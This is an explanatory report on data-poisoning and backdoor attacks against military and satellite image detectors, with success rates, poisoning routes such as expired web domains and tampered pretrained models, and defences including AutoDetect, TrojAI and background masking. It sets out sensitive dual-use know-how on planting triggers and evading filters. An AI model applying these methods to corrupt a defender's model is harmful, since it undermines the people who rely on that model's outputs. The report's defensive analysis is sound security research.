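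Later attacks are more flexible. *DETOUR* (2026) describes AnywhereDoor, in which a single trigger can cause different errors and works anywhere in the image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes Detector Collapse, in which one backdoor makes the detector miss objects, report ones that aren't there, and misidentify others across a whole scene at once. An analyst would notice this more easily than one missing launcher, but it could make the entire image useless.

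*BadDet+* (2026) claims to make the renaming and hiding attacks more robust under realistic conditions than earlier work did. It also describes backdoors as less explored in detectors than in classifiers.

### Hiding the trigger in a satellite image

A chessboard or a white square is easy to see if somebody looks at the image. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, spread a faint trigger over the whole picture instead. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version, which holds the broad areas of light and dark, and the fine detail, which holds edges and texture. They blended only the coarse versions of the clean image and a second image, the trigger:

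c′ = (1 − α)c + αc_t

Here c and c_t are the coarse versions of the clean image and the trigger. The software then rebuilds the picture from c′ and the clean image's fine detail. Buildings and roads keep their sharp edges, and mainly the overall shading changes. The team's trigger was either the average of ten images from different categories or a picture stitched from slices of them.

The tested classifiers name a whole scene, such as "airport" or "forest". The UCM collection had 1,050 training images at 30 centimetres per pixel, and the AID collection had 5,000 at 50 centimetres to 8 metres per pixel. The poisoning rate was 30 percent. The table shows the results for ResNet18, a common network.

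| Trigger | UCM, clean accuracy | UCM, success | AID, clean accuracy | AID, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Slight warping of the image | 82.7% | 21.3% | 76.8% | 23.9% |
| Wavelet, averaged images | 92.2% | 73.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Wavelet, stitched slices | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

These success rates count any error on a marked image, including errors the network would have made anyway. On UCM, the network misclassified 17.3 percent of clean images and 21.3 percent of images with the warped trigger, so the backdoor added only about 4 points. On AID it added less than 1. The wavelet results are too high for ordinary errors to explain. Hiding the trigger made the attack less effective, though, since the stitched version succeeded more often but left faint horizontal bands in the picture.

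Dräger and colleagues also attacked segmentation networks. On aerial images of a German town, the wavelet attack made one network mislabel 86 percent of the pixels in marked images, and it labeled some of the roads as cars. The network's F1 score on clean images fell from 82.5 to 75.2 percent.

Nobody could build this trigger on the ground, because it alters the shading of the whole image. The adversary would have to edit the training files and then the images the army's model receives once deployed. The scene categories contain no military vehicles, so the results do not show that the method would hide a truck.

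### Printed triggers

An opponent without access to the images a model receives after training needs a trigger that it can put on or beside a vehicle. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested a physical trigger, a printed white patch stuck on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone, which were then filmed with an iPhone. The poisoned detector missed the marked objects and found the unmarked ones. The paper shows this in example pictures but gives no success rate.

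Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, found that earlier triggers often failed in the real world, mainly because attackers had pasted them into every training image at the same size. A trigger on a distant car appears smaller than any the detector learned. Qian and colleagues scaled the trigger with the object it marked, and also trained the detector on triggers distorted by simulated lighting and other disturbances. They report higher real-world success, but the second measure changes the training procedure, so an adversary who can only contribute images could not use it.

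Scaling the trigger does not help once it becomes too small for the camera to resolve. Luo and colleagues' digital trigger was a tenth of the object's width and a tenth of its height. On a truck 8 metres by 2.5, that would be a patch of 80 by 25 centimetres, or about 3 pixels by 1 in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel. An adversary would need a larger trigger, perhaps something on the ground such as a trailer parked in a particular position, but none of these experiments tested that on overhead images of vehicles.

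### TNO's test on military vehicles

The most direct evidence on military targets comes from TNO, the Dutch organisation that also tested the camera overlay. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) first tried to poison two detectors, then proposed a way to find poisoned images. They built a collection called MilCivVeh from public pictures, with 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Most were photographed from the ground, and the vehicles appear fairly large.

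The team used Chan and colleagues' global renaming attack. They blended a colourful square into the top left corner of some training images at an opacity of 0.8 and renamed every object in those images "military truck". They tried nine sizes of square, from 10 to 50 pixels on a side. They fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the much newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned dataset.

For each detector, they measured F1 on clean test images and the attack's success rate on test images that all carried the trigger. The table gives the range over the nine sizes, with the average in the last column.

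| Detector | Poisoning rate | F1, clean images | Success rate | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% | 21.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% | 42.6% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9% | – | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% | 7.6% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% | 23.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% | 42.7% |

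The highest success rate, 52.2 percent, came from YOLOv3 at a 40 percent poisoning rate with the largest square. That detector's F1 on clean images was 71.5 percent, almost 23 points lower than without poisoning, so a developer with a correctly labelled test set would have had a clear warning. YOLOv10's 39.4 percent success rate at a 30 percent poisoning rate looks like an outlier, because it came from the smallest square and the other eight sizes gave between 17.3 and 24.0 percent.

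Even these modest figures may overstate the trigger's effect. Liezenga and colleagues found that in many cases the detectors misidentified vehicles as military trucks about as often in clean images as in marked ones, or more often, so the trigger added nothing. As in the example of the 300 tanks, the detectors may have learned from the false labels that tanks and cars are often called trucks, with or without a coloured square in the corner.

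The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Average success was almost the same for both detectors and rose steeply with the share of false labels, while the size of the square made no consistent difference. The lack of a clear size effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chan and colleagues found that a larger trigger mainly helped to invent or hide objects, and TNO tested only renaming them. A better test would compare these detectors with one trained on the same false labels but without the square.

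TNO's attack was also weaker than the original. At a 30 percent poisoning rate, Chan and colleagues reported success rates for YOLOv3 of 48.5 percent on COCO and a doubtful 75.7 percent on VOC2007, while TNO reached at most 28.9 percent. One reason may be how the teams assembled their data. Chan and colleagues' formula adds the altered images to the complete clean collection, whereas TNO describes altering images within the collection. If both descriptions are accurate, Chan's detectors also trained on an unmarked copy of each altered image with the correct class labels. Only the trigger would then explain why the two copies had different labels, which would make it much easier to learn. Gu and colleagues also added marked copies to the clean data.

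Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable, but that such attacks on detectors are still underdeveloped. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. It shows that mislabelling a fifth or more of the data harms a detector, which a developer would expect, but not whether the backdoor itself worked. The team also notes that the dataset is small and contains few images taken from above.

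### Fewer altered images

Other attacks on detectors needed far fewer false labels. Luo and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 5 percent on COCO. They put a white patch in the centre of the chosen objects and shrank their bounding boxes to zero size, so that training treated the objects as background. They argue that a reviewer would hardly notice, since labellers often overlook objects in crowded pictures.

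They also trained each detector on clean data and tested it on the same marked images, the control that TNO's result lacks. The table gives mAP averaged over several overlap requirements, a stricter measure than the one used so far.

| Detector | Clean training, clean images | Clean training, marked images | Poisoned training, clean images | Poisoned training, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
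| Faster R-CNN | 37.4% | 35.2% | 36.9% | 10.6% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0% | 35.7% | 39.0% | 7.7% |
| TOOD | 41.7% | 39.2% | 41.1% | 13.5% |

Covering part of each object with the patch lowered the clean detectors' scores by 2 to 4 points. The poisoned detectors' scores fell by 26 to 31 points, so the backdoor caused most of that drop. Poisoning lowered scores on clean images by no more than 1 point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. After the team fine-tuned the poisoned Faster R-CNN on clean images, its mAP on patched images was still below 15 percent.

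The 5 percent may understate the share of images an adversary would have to alter, because Luo and colleagues' notation counts objects rather than images. COCO has about 7.6 labelled objects per image, so if the team picked 5 percent of the objects at random, the altered ones could be spread over up to about a third of the images. An adversary might alter fewer images by choosing ones with many objects and altering every object in them, but the reviewer would then be more likely to notice the missing boxes.

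Luo's and TNO's results are compatible because they concern different attacks. Luo's hides objects with a patch placed on them, while TNO's makes the model mislabel objects with a square in a distant corner of the image. Chan and colleagues had already found it difficult to cause mislabeling across a whole image. An army that wanted to conceal its launchers from an enemy's detector would prefer the hiding attack.

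### Correct labels

When the training labels are correct, an adversary can mislead the model only by changing the pixels. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of this attack that needs no trigger. The adversary wants the trained classifier to misname one particular object, such as a certain car, and makes changes too faint to notice to other training images, usually less than 1 percent of them.

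The method uses the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that an image causes in the model's parameters during training. Suppose the adversary wants the model to call a tank x* a truck. It alters photographs of real trucks, correctly labelled "truck", until their gradient resembles the one that the tank would produce if somebody had labelled it "truck":

∇L(θ, x + δ, "truck") ≈ ∇L(θ, x*, "truck")

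Here x is a photograph of a truck and δ is the faint change to it. In practice the adversary matches averages over many altered images and several views of the target. Training on the altered trucks then moves the model in about the same direction as training on the mislabelled tank would, although the tank is never in the training set.

Earlier researchers matched only the direction of the gradient, and tested each attack on the same picture of the target they had used to prepare it. When Chen and colleagues tested the leading earlier method on a car seen from other angles, it worked mainly near the angle the attacker had used. Their own method matches the gradient's size as well as its direction, and they report that it improved success by an average of 19.49 percent over the earlier method when poisoning CIFAR-10. When the background and lighting varied, their attack succeeded 54.92 percent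 of the time, compared with zero without poisoning.

This falls well short of an attack on a military detector. The models were classifiers, and the adversary knew the training set and could edit individual pixels in it. Liezenga and colleagues warn that clean-label methods, if adapted to detectors, would pose a much greater risk than the attack they tested. That may already have happened, since Qian and colleagues report that Ma and others put a backdoor in a detector using correctly annotated images, a method that works even when a curator checks the images.

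### Does the number or the share count?

Raising the poisoning rate generally makes a backdoor more reliable and the model worse on clean images. Gu and colleagues found this for digits, where poisoning 10 percent of the images was enough for a reliable backdoor. Dräger and colleagues found the same for satellite scenes, where raising the rate from 10 to 40 percent with a very faint trigger lowered accuracy on clean images from about 92 to 63 percent, as did Luo and colleagues for a detector. But all three studies kept the training set the same size, so the number of altered images rose along with their share.

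The tank example suggests why the number might matter more. If the 300 marked tanks were among 100,000 tank images instead of 1,000, a model that ignored the marker would give "truck" a probability of only 0.3 percent, so its loss on each marked tank would rise from 1.2 to 5.8. Each marked image would therefore push the model harder towards learning the marker, while the false labels would hardly affect its predictions for unmarked tanks. But the marked images would also make up a smaller part of each training step, and the example doesn't show which effect would be stronger in a real network.

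Dräger and colleagues' results hint that, for classifiers, the number of altered images may matter as well as their share. They altered 30 percent of the training images in each of two collections, which came to 315 images in UCM and 1,500 in AID. The white square succeeded 45 percent of the time on UCM and 94 percent on AID. However, the collections differ in content and resolution, and the network trained on AID trained for nearly five times as many steps. For detectors, none of the experiments separates the effect of the number of altered images from the effect of their share.

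Whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of altered images affects how to read TNO's result. Even a 40 percent rate in MilCivVeh means fewer than 600 altered images, which may have been too few for the model to learn the trigger. If the share matters, an adversary would have to alter 200,000 images in a collection of a million to reach 20 percent. But a few thousand might be enough if the number matters, and the loss of clean accuracy that would have exposed TNO's attack might then be too small to notice.

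## How could poisoned images enter a military dataset, and can they be found?

To poison a model, an adversary must get altered images or labels into its training. Liezenga and colleagues write that military developers are adopting public datasets and pretrained models because building a detector without them takes a very long time and is sometimes impossible. An adversary could tamper with such a dataset or model, corrupt the labelling, or arrange what the cameras record.

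### Public datasets

Many of the largest image collections are only lists of captioned web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an adversary could buy domain names that their owners had let lapse and put different pictures at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions in the published list, but can choose a domain whose pictures have useful ones. If the old caption is "truck", replacing the picture with one of something else has the same effect as a false label.

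"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined which expired domains were for sale in ten image collections. By buying $60 worth of these domains, an attacker could have replaced 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the pictures, depending on the collection. Older collections were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

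The safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher lists a hash for each picture, and the user's software rejects any picture that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten collections now do this. However, the check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, and it accepts any that were already poisoned when the publisher listed their hashes.

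Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset as large as LAION. LAION's pictures come from ordinary web pages, so such an attack would probably reach an army through a general-purpose model pretrained on them rather than through the army's own satellite images.

### Pretrained models

An adversary can also download a published model, fine-tune it to add a backdoor, and upload it again under a similar name. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this route. It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors launched in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The report also describes how the security firm Wiz got into private models on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. An intruder with that access might alter a model without changing its name.

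A buyer can check who published a model and compare the file's hash with one the publisher supplied separately. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since its release, but not that the publisher trained it on clean data. TrojAI researchers ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. Reese and colleagues warn against treating this finding as a guarantee of safety.

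### Outside labelling

A labeller can usually change an image's label but not its pixels, so a dishonest one needs a trigger that already appears in the images. Reese and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor. The trigger is an ordinary feature, such as a red car, and the adversary mislabels some of the images that contain it without altering them.

An army can look for deliberately false labels by having a second person independently label a sample of the images. Suppose a labeller falsifies 300 labels in a set of 100,000, and the army rechecks a random 5 percent. The check will turn up about 15 of the false labels and, if honest labellers make mistakes on 2 percent of images, about 100 ordinary errors. To detect the tampering, reviewers would have to notice that 15 of the 115 disagreements involve the same object and the same wrong name. If they only corrected each disagreement, the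 other 285 false labels would stay in the set.

### Objects placed on the ground

An opponent can also change what the army photographs. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an opponent might attach patches to vehicles or buildings it expects the army to record. The army's own labellers will still name the vehicles correctly, so the opponent has to create a misleading pattern without false labels. For example, it might keep a certain object near its buses and away from its launchers, so that the model learns to treat the object as evidence of a bus.

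The opponent must guess which images the developer will use, and enough of those images must show places the opponent controls. If a dataset has 2,000 images of buses and only 100 come from the opponent's territory, the object can appear in at most 5 percent of the bus images. Learning to associate the object with buses would then do little to improve a model's accuracy. Collecting images from many places is therefore a good safeguard for common vehicles. It works less well for a new launcher that only the opponent owns, because every image of the launcher may come from the opponent's territory.

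The experiments don't establish how well this route would work. Gu and colleagues triggered a backdoor with a real Post-it note, but they had planted it by editing image files. Liezenga and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether patches physically placed in a scene would have the same effect as patches pasted into images.

### How AutoDetect looks for pasted patches

Liezenga and colleagues designed AutoDetect to inspect training images before anyone trains a detector on them. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The network gets good at rebuilding the kinds of things it saw in training and tends to do badly on anything unusual. The method has four steps:

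1. The team trains the autoencoder on the everyday photographs in COCO.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds a small set of images known to be clean, 99 of them for the military collection. The software records the error at every pixel.
3. A window of 25 by 25 pixels slides across each image of 320 by 320 pixels, one pixel at a time. The software averages the error inside each window and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to these averages.
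4. The software then does the same for an image under inspection, but keeps only its worst window. If that window's error lies above a chosen percentile of the bell curve, the software flags the image. The team suggests the 95th percentile or higher.

An invented example shows why the error has to be averaged over small areas. Suppose windows in clean images have an average error of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, which puts the 95th percentile at about 0.0166. A pasted patch of 25 by 25 pixels has an error of 0.030. The patch covers just 0.6 percent of the image, so it would raise the average error of the whole image only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. A window that fits the patch exactly has an average error of 0.030, well above the 95th percentile.

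The same averaging hides small patches. A 10-by-10-pixel patch fills only 16 percent of the window, so the window's error would be 0.0132, below the limit. In the team's tests on COCO with the 25-pixel window, AutoDetect did little better than guessing on patches of 10 or 15 pixels. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, 15 pixels cover 4.5 metres, so the method could miss a fairly large object. A smaller window helped with 15-pixel patches, but 10-pixel patches remained hard to find.

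A user can't tell from the suggested percentile how many clean images the software will flag. Each image contains 87,616 overlapping windows, and about 5 percent of the windows in clean images should exceed the 95th percentile. As described, the rule would probably flag a great many clean images. But the team reports 95 percent accuracy at this setting on VOC2007, so its software may work somewhat differently from the description.

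### What the scores mean

The team compared methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of poisoned images a method flags against the share of clean images it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

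| Method | Military vehicles | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |
| TRACE | not tested | 0.924 | 0.939 |

PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and it needs no clean images for comparison. It came close to AutoDetect on the military set but did much worse on the larger collections. It was so slow that the team ran it on only a tenth of COCO's test images and a quarter of VOC2007's. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where defects are easy to spot because every picture shows nearly the same product. Three other inspection methods scored about 0.5 on COCO. TRACE needs access to a trained model, and its scores come from its own developers.

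All the patches in this comparison measured 25 by 25 pixels, the same as AutoDetect's window. In the COCO tests, AutoDetect did best when its window matched the patch size, which a defender wouldn't know in advance. The patch's appearance mattered too. A high-contrast chessboard was easiest to find, and a picture of a banana with a white border was hardest.

### Filtering a large collection

In the team's test sets, every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half the images were poisoned. That share doesn't affect the AUROC, but it does affect how likely a flagged image is to be poisoned.

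In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 images, 1,000 are poisoned. A filter catches 90 percent of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 10 percent of the clean ones. This is slightly better than a filter with an AUROC of 0.941 would do if the scores of clean and poisoned images followed two bell curves of equal width. That filter could catch about 87 percent of the poisoned images while wrongly flagging 13 percent of the clean ones.

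- poisoned images flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- clean images flagged: 0.10 × 99,000 = 9,900
- total flagged: 10,800, of which one in twelve is poisoned

A clean collection of the same size would produce 10,000 flags, so the total alone would hardly reveal the attack. The developer has to look at the flagged images or discard them all.

Discarding the flagged images would leave 89,200, which is probably enough for common trucks. However, the filter flags whatever the autoencoder rebuilds badly, so the 9,900 clean images lost would not be a random sample. If a new launcher with unusual camouflage appeared in only 200 images, the filter might remove many of them. Checking the flagged images by eye would avoid this loss. At 20 seconds each, it would take 60 hours, compared with 556 hours for the full collection. A reviewer would notice a bright square in the corner of a picture but could easily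 miss a less obvious trigger.

The filter would also miss 100 poisoned images, about 0.11 percent of the images left after discarding. That share is far below any used in the detector experiments. TNO's attack achieved little even with 20 percent of images poisoned, and Luo and colleagues used 5 percent. But *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which compares attacks on a common benchmark, concludes that the percentage of poisoned data isn't a useful way to compare them. Carlini and colleagues cite certain attacks that worked on uncurated web datasets with only 0.001 percent of the data poisoned.

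There is also evidence that a small number of poisoned images can be enough to compromise a classifier. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) replaced a tenth of the images in one class with mislabelled images that carried a trigger. This meant fewer than 100 images in a collection of flower photographs and at most 500 in CIFAR-10. With several combinations of network and trigger, the attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The poisoned images made up 1 to 2.5 percent of the training data, a much larger share than the 0.11 percent left by the filter, though the numbers of images are closer.

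The 100 missed images could therefore corrupt a detector, but these results don't show whether they would. The obvious test is to retrain the detector on the filtered collection and measure the attack again, which Liezenga and colleagues leave to future work.

### Triggers that belong in the scene

AutoDetect measures how hard it is for an autoencoder to rebuild part of an image, and ignores the labels. If the trigger is an ordinary trailer, the autoencoder may rebuild it as well as any other vehicle, so nothing in the image looks suspicious. The poisoning shows only in a pattern across images, such as tanks being labeled "truck" only when a trailer stands beside them, and a filter that judges each image separately can't detect that pattern. Liezenga and colleagues themselves expect AutoDetect to do badly against poisoning without patches.

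A better test would compare how often independent labellers disagree with the original labels when a trailer is present and when it isn't. This requires someone to suspect trailers, or to list all the objects in every image. It would also miss an opponent who placed the trailers physically, because those labels would be correct. A strong association between trailers and one type of vehicle might still show up in the count, but many such associations arise without tampering.

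### Fine-tuning on trusted images

A developer who can't inspect the original data can train the finished model further on trusted images. Truong and colleagues tested this on their poisoned classifiers, using a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one. (They report a fifth, but they split the data 76 to 19.) A few rounds of extra training greatly reduced the backdoors' success and left accuracy unchanged. One network, NasNet, still classified images with a black square as the attacker intended almost 20 percent of the time. Before the extra training, the poisoned models had scored almost the same on clean and poisoned validation images, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed them.

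Fine-tuning on trusted images never directly penalises the model's response to the trigger, because those images don't contain it. The backdoor weakens only if the extra training happens to change the parameters it depends on, which may be why the results vary so much between attacks. In Chan and colleagues' tests on detectors, fine-tuning removed most of the renaming backdoors but left those that hid or invented people largely intact. An army also needs enough trustworthy images, and it may have chosen a pretrained model because it had few of its own.

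### Searching the model for a backdoor

The TrojAI programme asked research teams to determine whether a finished model contained a backdoor, without seeing its training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the teams' software on models it kept hidden from them. In total, the organisers built 19,264 models for image recognition, language and other tasks, and planted backdoors in about half.

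Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on smaller models and when the examiner has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that, when added to clean images, makes the model give a particular wrong answer on many of them. If a small pattern is enough, the model may have learned to respond to it in training.

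The programme ran two rounds on object detectors, with triggers that could delete, add, move or relabel bounding boxes. In one example, the trigger was in a roundabout, where it could have been mistaken for public art. A team led by Purdue University used trigger inversion and reached an AUROC of 0.96 in the 2022 round and 0.93 in the 2023 round.

These scores are encouraging, but the teams had 144 and 121 example models to learn from in the two rounds. An army that buys a single model may have no such examples. About half the models in the rounds also had backdoors, so the false alarm problem applies here too. If only one purchased model in a hundred had a backdoor, most alarms would be false at error rates like those in the filtering example. But an army buys far fewer models than images, so it could investigate each alarm.

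Trigger inversion also assumes a small, consistent trigger. It can work poorly when several triggers produce the same wrong answer, or when the trigger looks like an ordinary part of the scene, so it could miss the trailer that AutoDetect misses.

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI because a poorly trained model can behave much like a backdoored one. The researchers also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. Some come from shortcuts, like the MSTAR networks' reliance on the grass around each vehicle. Someone looking for sabotage would count one as a false alarm, but an opponent could still exploit it.

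### Repairing a backdoored model

TrojAI later tested repairs as well. It scored them by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that a repair removes by the share of accuracy that it keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90 to 18 percent while accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent, fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76.

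In a round on image classifiers, removing some of the network's weights scored 0.52 and reduced accuracy on models without a backdoor to 51 percent, so an army that used it as a precaution could ruin a good model. A method from the research institute SRI International, which corrects the network's internal signals as it processes each image, kept accuracy on clean models at 98 percent. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in a table. SRI had trained the method on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and the method used 300 clean images for reference. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved.

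### The Satellite Data Poisoning Project

Satellite images have received less attention. In 2022 Xu and colleagues described research on backdoors in remote sensing as still in its infancy. geoLab, at the university William & Mary in Virginia, says its Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP) aims to test a range of poisoning attacks and defences on deep-learning models for satellite imagery, which it calls a critical part of national security infrastructure. The project's page gives its dates as "Summer 2019 to Present" and names six people, but lists no findings or publications.

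## How can a trained model be made harder to mislead?

Clean training images don't protect a model from evasion, because the model can still learn from them to associate trucks with roads. A developer can test for that association before the army uses the model, try to remove it through training, or add other checks alongside the model. Every defence reduces accuracy, costs money or takes up analysts' time, and an opponent who learns of it can look for a way round it.

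### Testing for reliance on the background

The masking experiments on radar images can also serve as an acceptance test. The developer hides the targets in one set of test images and the backgrounds in another, then compares the results with those on full images. A model that still identifies the vehicles when they are hidden has learned a shortcut from the background. Shaya trained a new network for each version of the images, which measures how much information about the vehicles each version contains. A buyer needs to know how one finished model behaves, and so should run all the versions through that model, preferably with the hidden areas replaced by other real ground instead of left blank.

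Overall accuracy can hide problems with particular vehicles. Li and colleagues measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter each contributed to the results of A-ConvNet, a small neural network that classifies radar images, for each vehicle type. For the four types that stood out least from the ground around them, the vehicle itself lowered the score for the correct answer. The network still classified 95.7 percent of test images correctly.

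A good result applies only to the backgrounds the developer tried. It is also little evidence that the model can resist computed patterns, which can work without any learned association.

### Training the habit away

One remedy is to train on the targets alone. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained car detectors on fewer than 1,000 aerial images, blacking out everything outside the labelled boxes and placing patches of random colours on the cars. The trained detectors work on ordinary images, so nobody has to find the cars first to mask their surroundings.

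Training only on masked images could teach the detector that anything not black is a car. Wang and colleagues therefore train first on ordinary images, then on masked ones, and finally on a mixture. They report confidence above 0.90 on clean images. Under attack, they report confidence up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and they say the gain held for printed patches too. Masking ought to help most against changes to the ground, but the attacker in these tests put patches on car roofs and was not allowed to change the ground. The main camera was also fixed above a street.

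Background swapping leaves surroundings in the picture but weakens their link with the label. The developer cuts out vehicles and other objects and pastes them onto ground from other images. In the invented road example, roads appeared in 95 percent of truck crops and 20 percent of the rest, and a truck without a road scored only 33 percent. If the developer gave half of all crops a background drawn at random from the whole collection, roads would appear in about 76 percent of truck crops and 39 percent of the rest. For the same truck without a road, the odds would become:

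8 × 0.2375 / 0.6125 = 3.1 to 1, or 76 percent

The score for the shed beside a road would drop from 61 to 40 percent, below the threshold. Swapping every background would make roads equally common behind trucks and everything else, so roads would no longer help the model distinguish trucks from other objects.

Swapping can introduce its own shortcut. If the developer pastes only the trucks, the model can learn to identify them by their cut edges, so the developer needs to paste other objects too. Swapping is harder with radar because pulses bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so the pasted image of a vehicle includes echoes from its old location.

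Random cropping is a milder version. According to Dong and colleagues, A-ConvNet is trained on 88-by-88-pixel windows cut from each 128-by-128 image, which allows 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions. The vehicle stays in view while the margin shifts. Dong and colleagues object that this requires knowing the target's size in advance, which an army can't count on with an opponent's equipment. The grass beside the vehicle also stays the same in every window.

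### Penalising the background's influence

Dong and colleagues proposed a different method, which they call a causal interventional regularizer. A regularizer is an extra term in the loss that steers training. A network's last layers turn an image into a list of features, some of which describe the vehicle and some the ground. A second network gives each feature a weight, and training then minimises:

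L = L(features) + λ · Σ L(weighted features)

Both terms measure how badly the network predicts the label, and λ sets how much the second one counts. The training is meant to give large weights to features of the vehicle and small weights to features of the ground. Accuracy on MSTAR, the standard set of military radar images, rose for all four networks.

| Network | Without the extra term | With it |
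|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| VGG16 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| ResNet18 | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| A-ConvNet, with random cropping | 98.4% | 99.2% |

VGG16 also improved from 96.4 to 98.4 percent on images taken with the radar pointed down at a steeper angle, and from 90.9 to 94.0 percent on unfamiliar versions of the T-72 tank, though it gained only half a point on one of those versions.

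These gains don't show that the networks stopped using the background. The formula doesn't specify which features belong to the ground. The second network learns its weights from the labels, and on MSTAR the ground predicts the label, so the network could just as well strengthen a feature that describes grass. Part of the gain might come simply from adding another network. Dong and colleagues did not put the vehicles on new ground, which would have shown whether the networks still used the background, and they tested no attacks. Of the five values of λ they tried, 0.1 worked best, and accuracy fell significantly when λ was much higher or lower.

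### What the model loses with the background

A target's surroundings mislead a model only when somebody has moved the target or changed the scene. Otherwise they are reliable evidence, and a model that ignores them makes more mistakes.

In the road example, the truck's appearance was eight times as common among trucks as among other things, so objects that look like this include 800 trucks for every 100 lookalikes. A model that ignores roads marks all 900 as trucks, while one that uses roads marks 760 of the trucks and 20 of the lookalikes. The second model spares the analyst 80 false alarms but misses 40 trucks, and it would miss all 800 if the opponent parked every truck away from roads. Training with half the backgrounds swapped would not remove this tradeoff, because the resulting model would also mark all 900 objects, but it would be harder to fool with a shed beside a road.

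How much context to keep therefore depends on who controls the ground. Someone counting cars in a friendly city has little reason to discard it, but an army looking for launchers that an opponent is trying to conceal has good reason to. Hiding the background only slightly reduced the performance of Shaya's network on familiar terrain and improved it on new terrain. An army could also run one model with context and one without, and send an analyst the images on which their results differ.

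### Checking whether an object fits its scene

The opposite approach uses the surroundings to check the label. If a pattern makes a detector label a launcher "bus", but the "bus" stands in a forest clearing among radar vehicles, the software can flag the mismatch. *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (I-Connect007, 2020) reports that Intel and Georgia Tech announced research into "coherence techniques" when they joined GARD, a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA on deceptive attacks. Published measurements of such checks on military scenes seem to be scarce.

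An opponent who controls the scene can make it match the false label. The same launcher would pass the check if it were parked in a bus depot, and the software might even give "bus" a higher confidence score. The opponent could also scatter old trailers in unlikely places until the analysts tire of the alerts.

If the software discards detections that don't fit their surroundings, it will discard a launcher in an orchard, and the developer will have rebuilt the shortcut that masking and swapping were meant to remove. Passing every mismatch to a person is safer, but the check can still examine only objects that the detector has found. To catch a missed launcher, it would have to detect that an expected object is missing, such as a vehicle from a site with fresh tracks and a loading crane.

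### Looking for the pattern itself

A computed pattern that hides a truck from a detector may be easier to find than the truck itself. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten patterns from earlier research into satellite images and trained a detector that found them with an F1 score of 0.999. An army could run such a detector alongside its main one and treat every pattern it finds as a sign that something is there.

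Van Etten then computed 24 new patterns to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images, making many of the patterns smaller or partly transparent. Van Etten trained a new patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24.

| | F1 for finding vehicles | F1 for finding the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.55 | – |
| Average of the 24 patterns | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Black-and-white pattern 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
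| Black-and-white pattern 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

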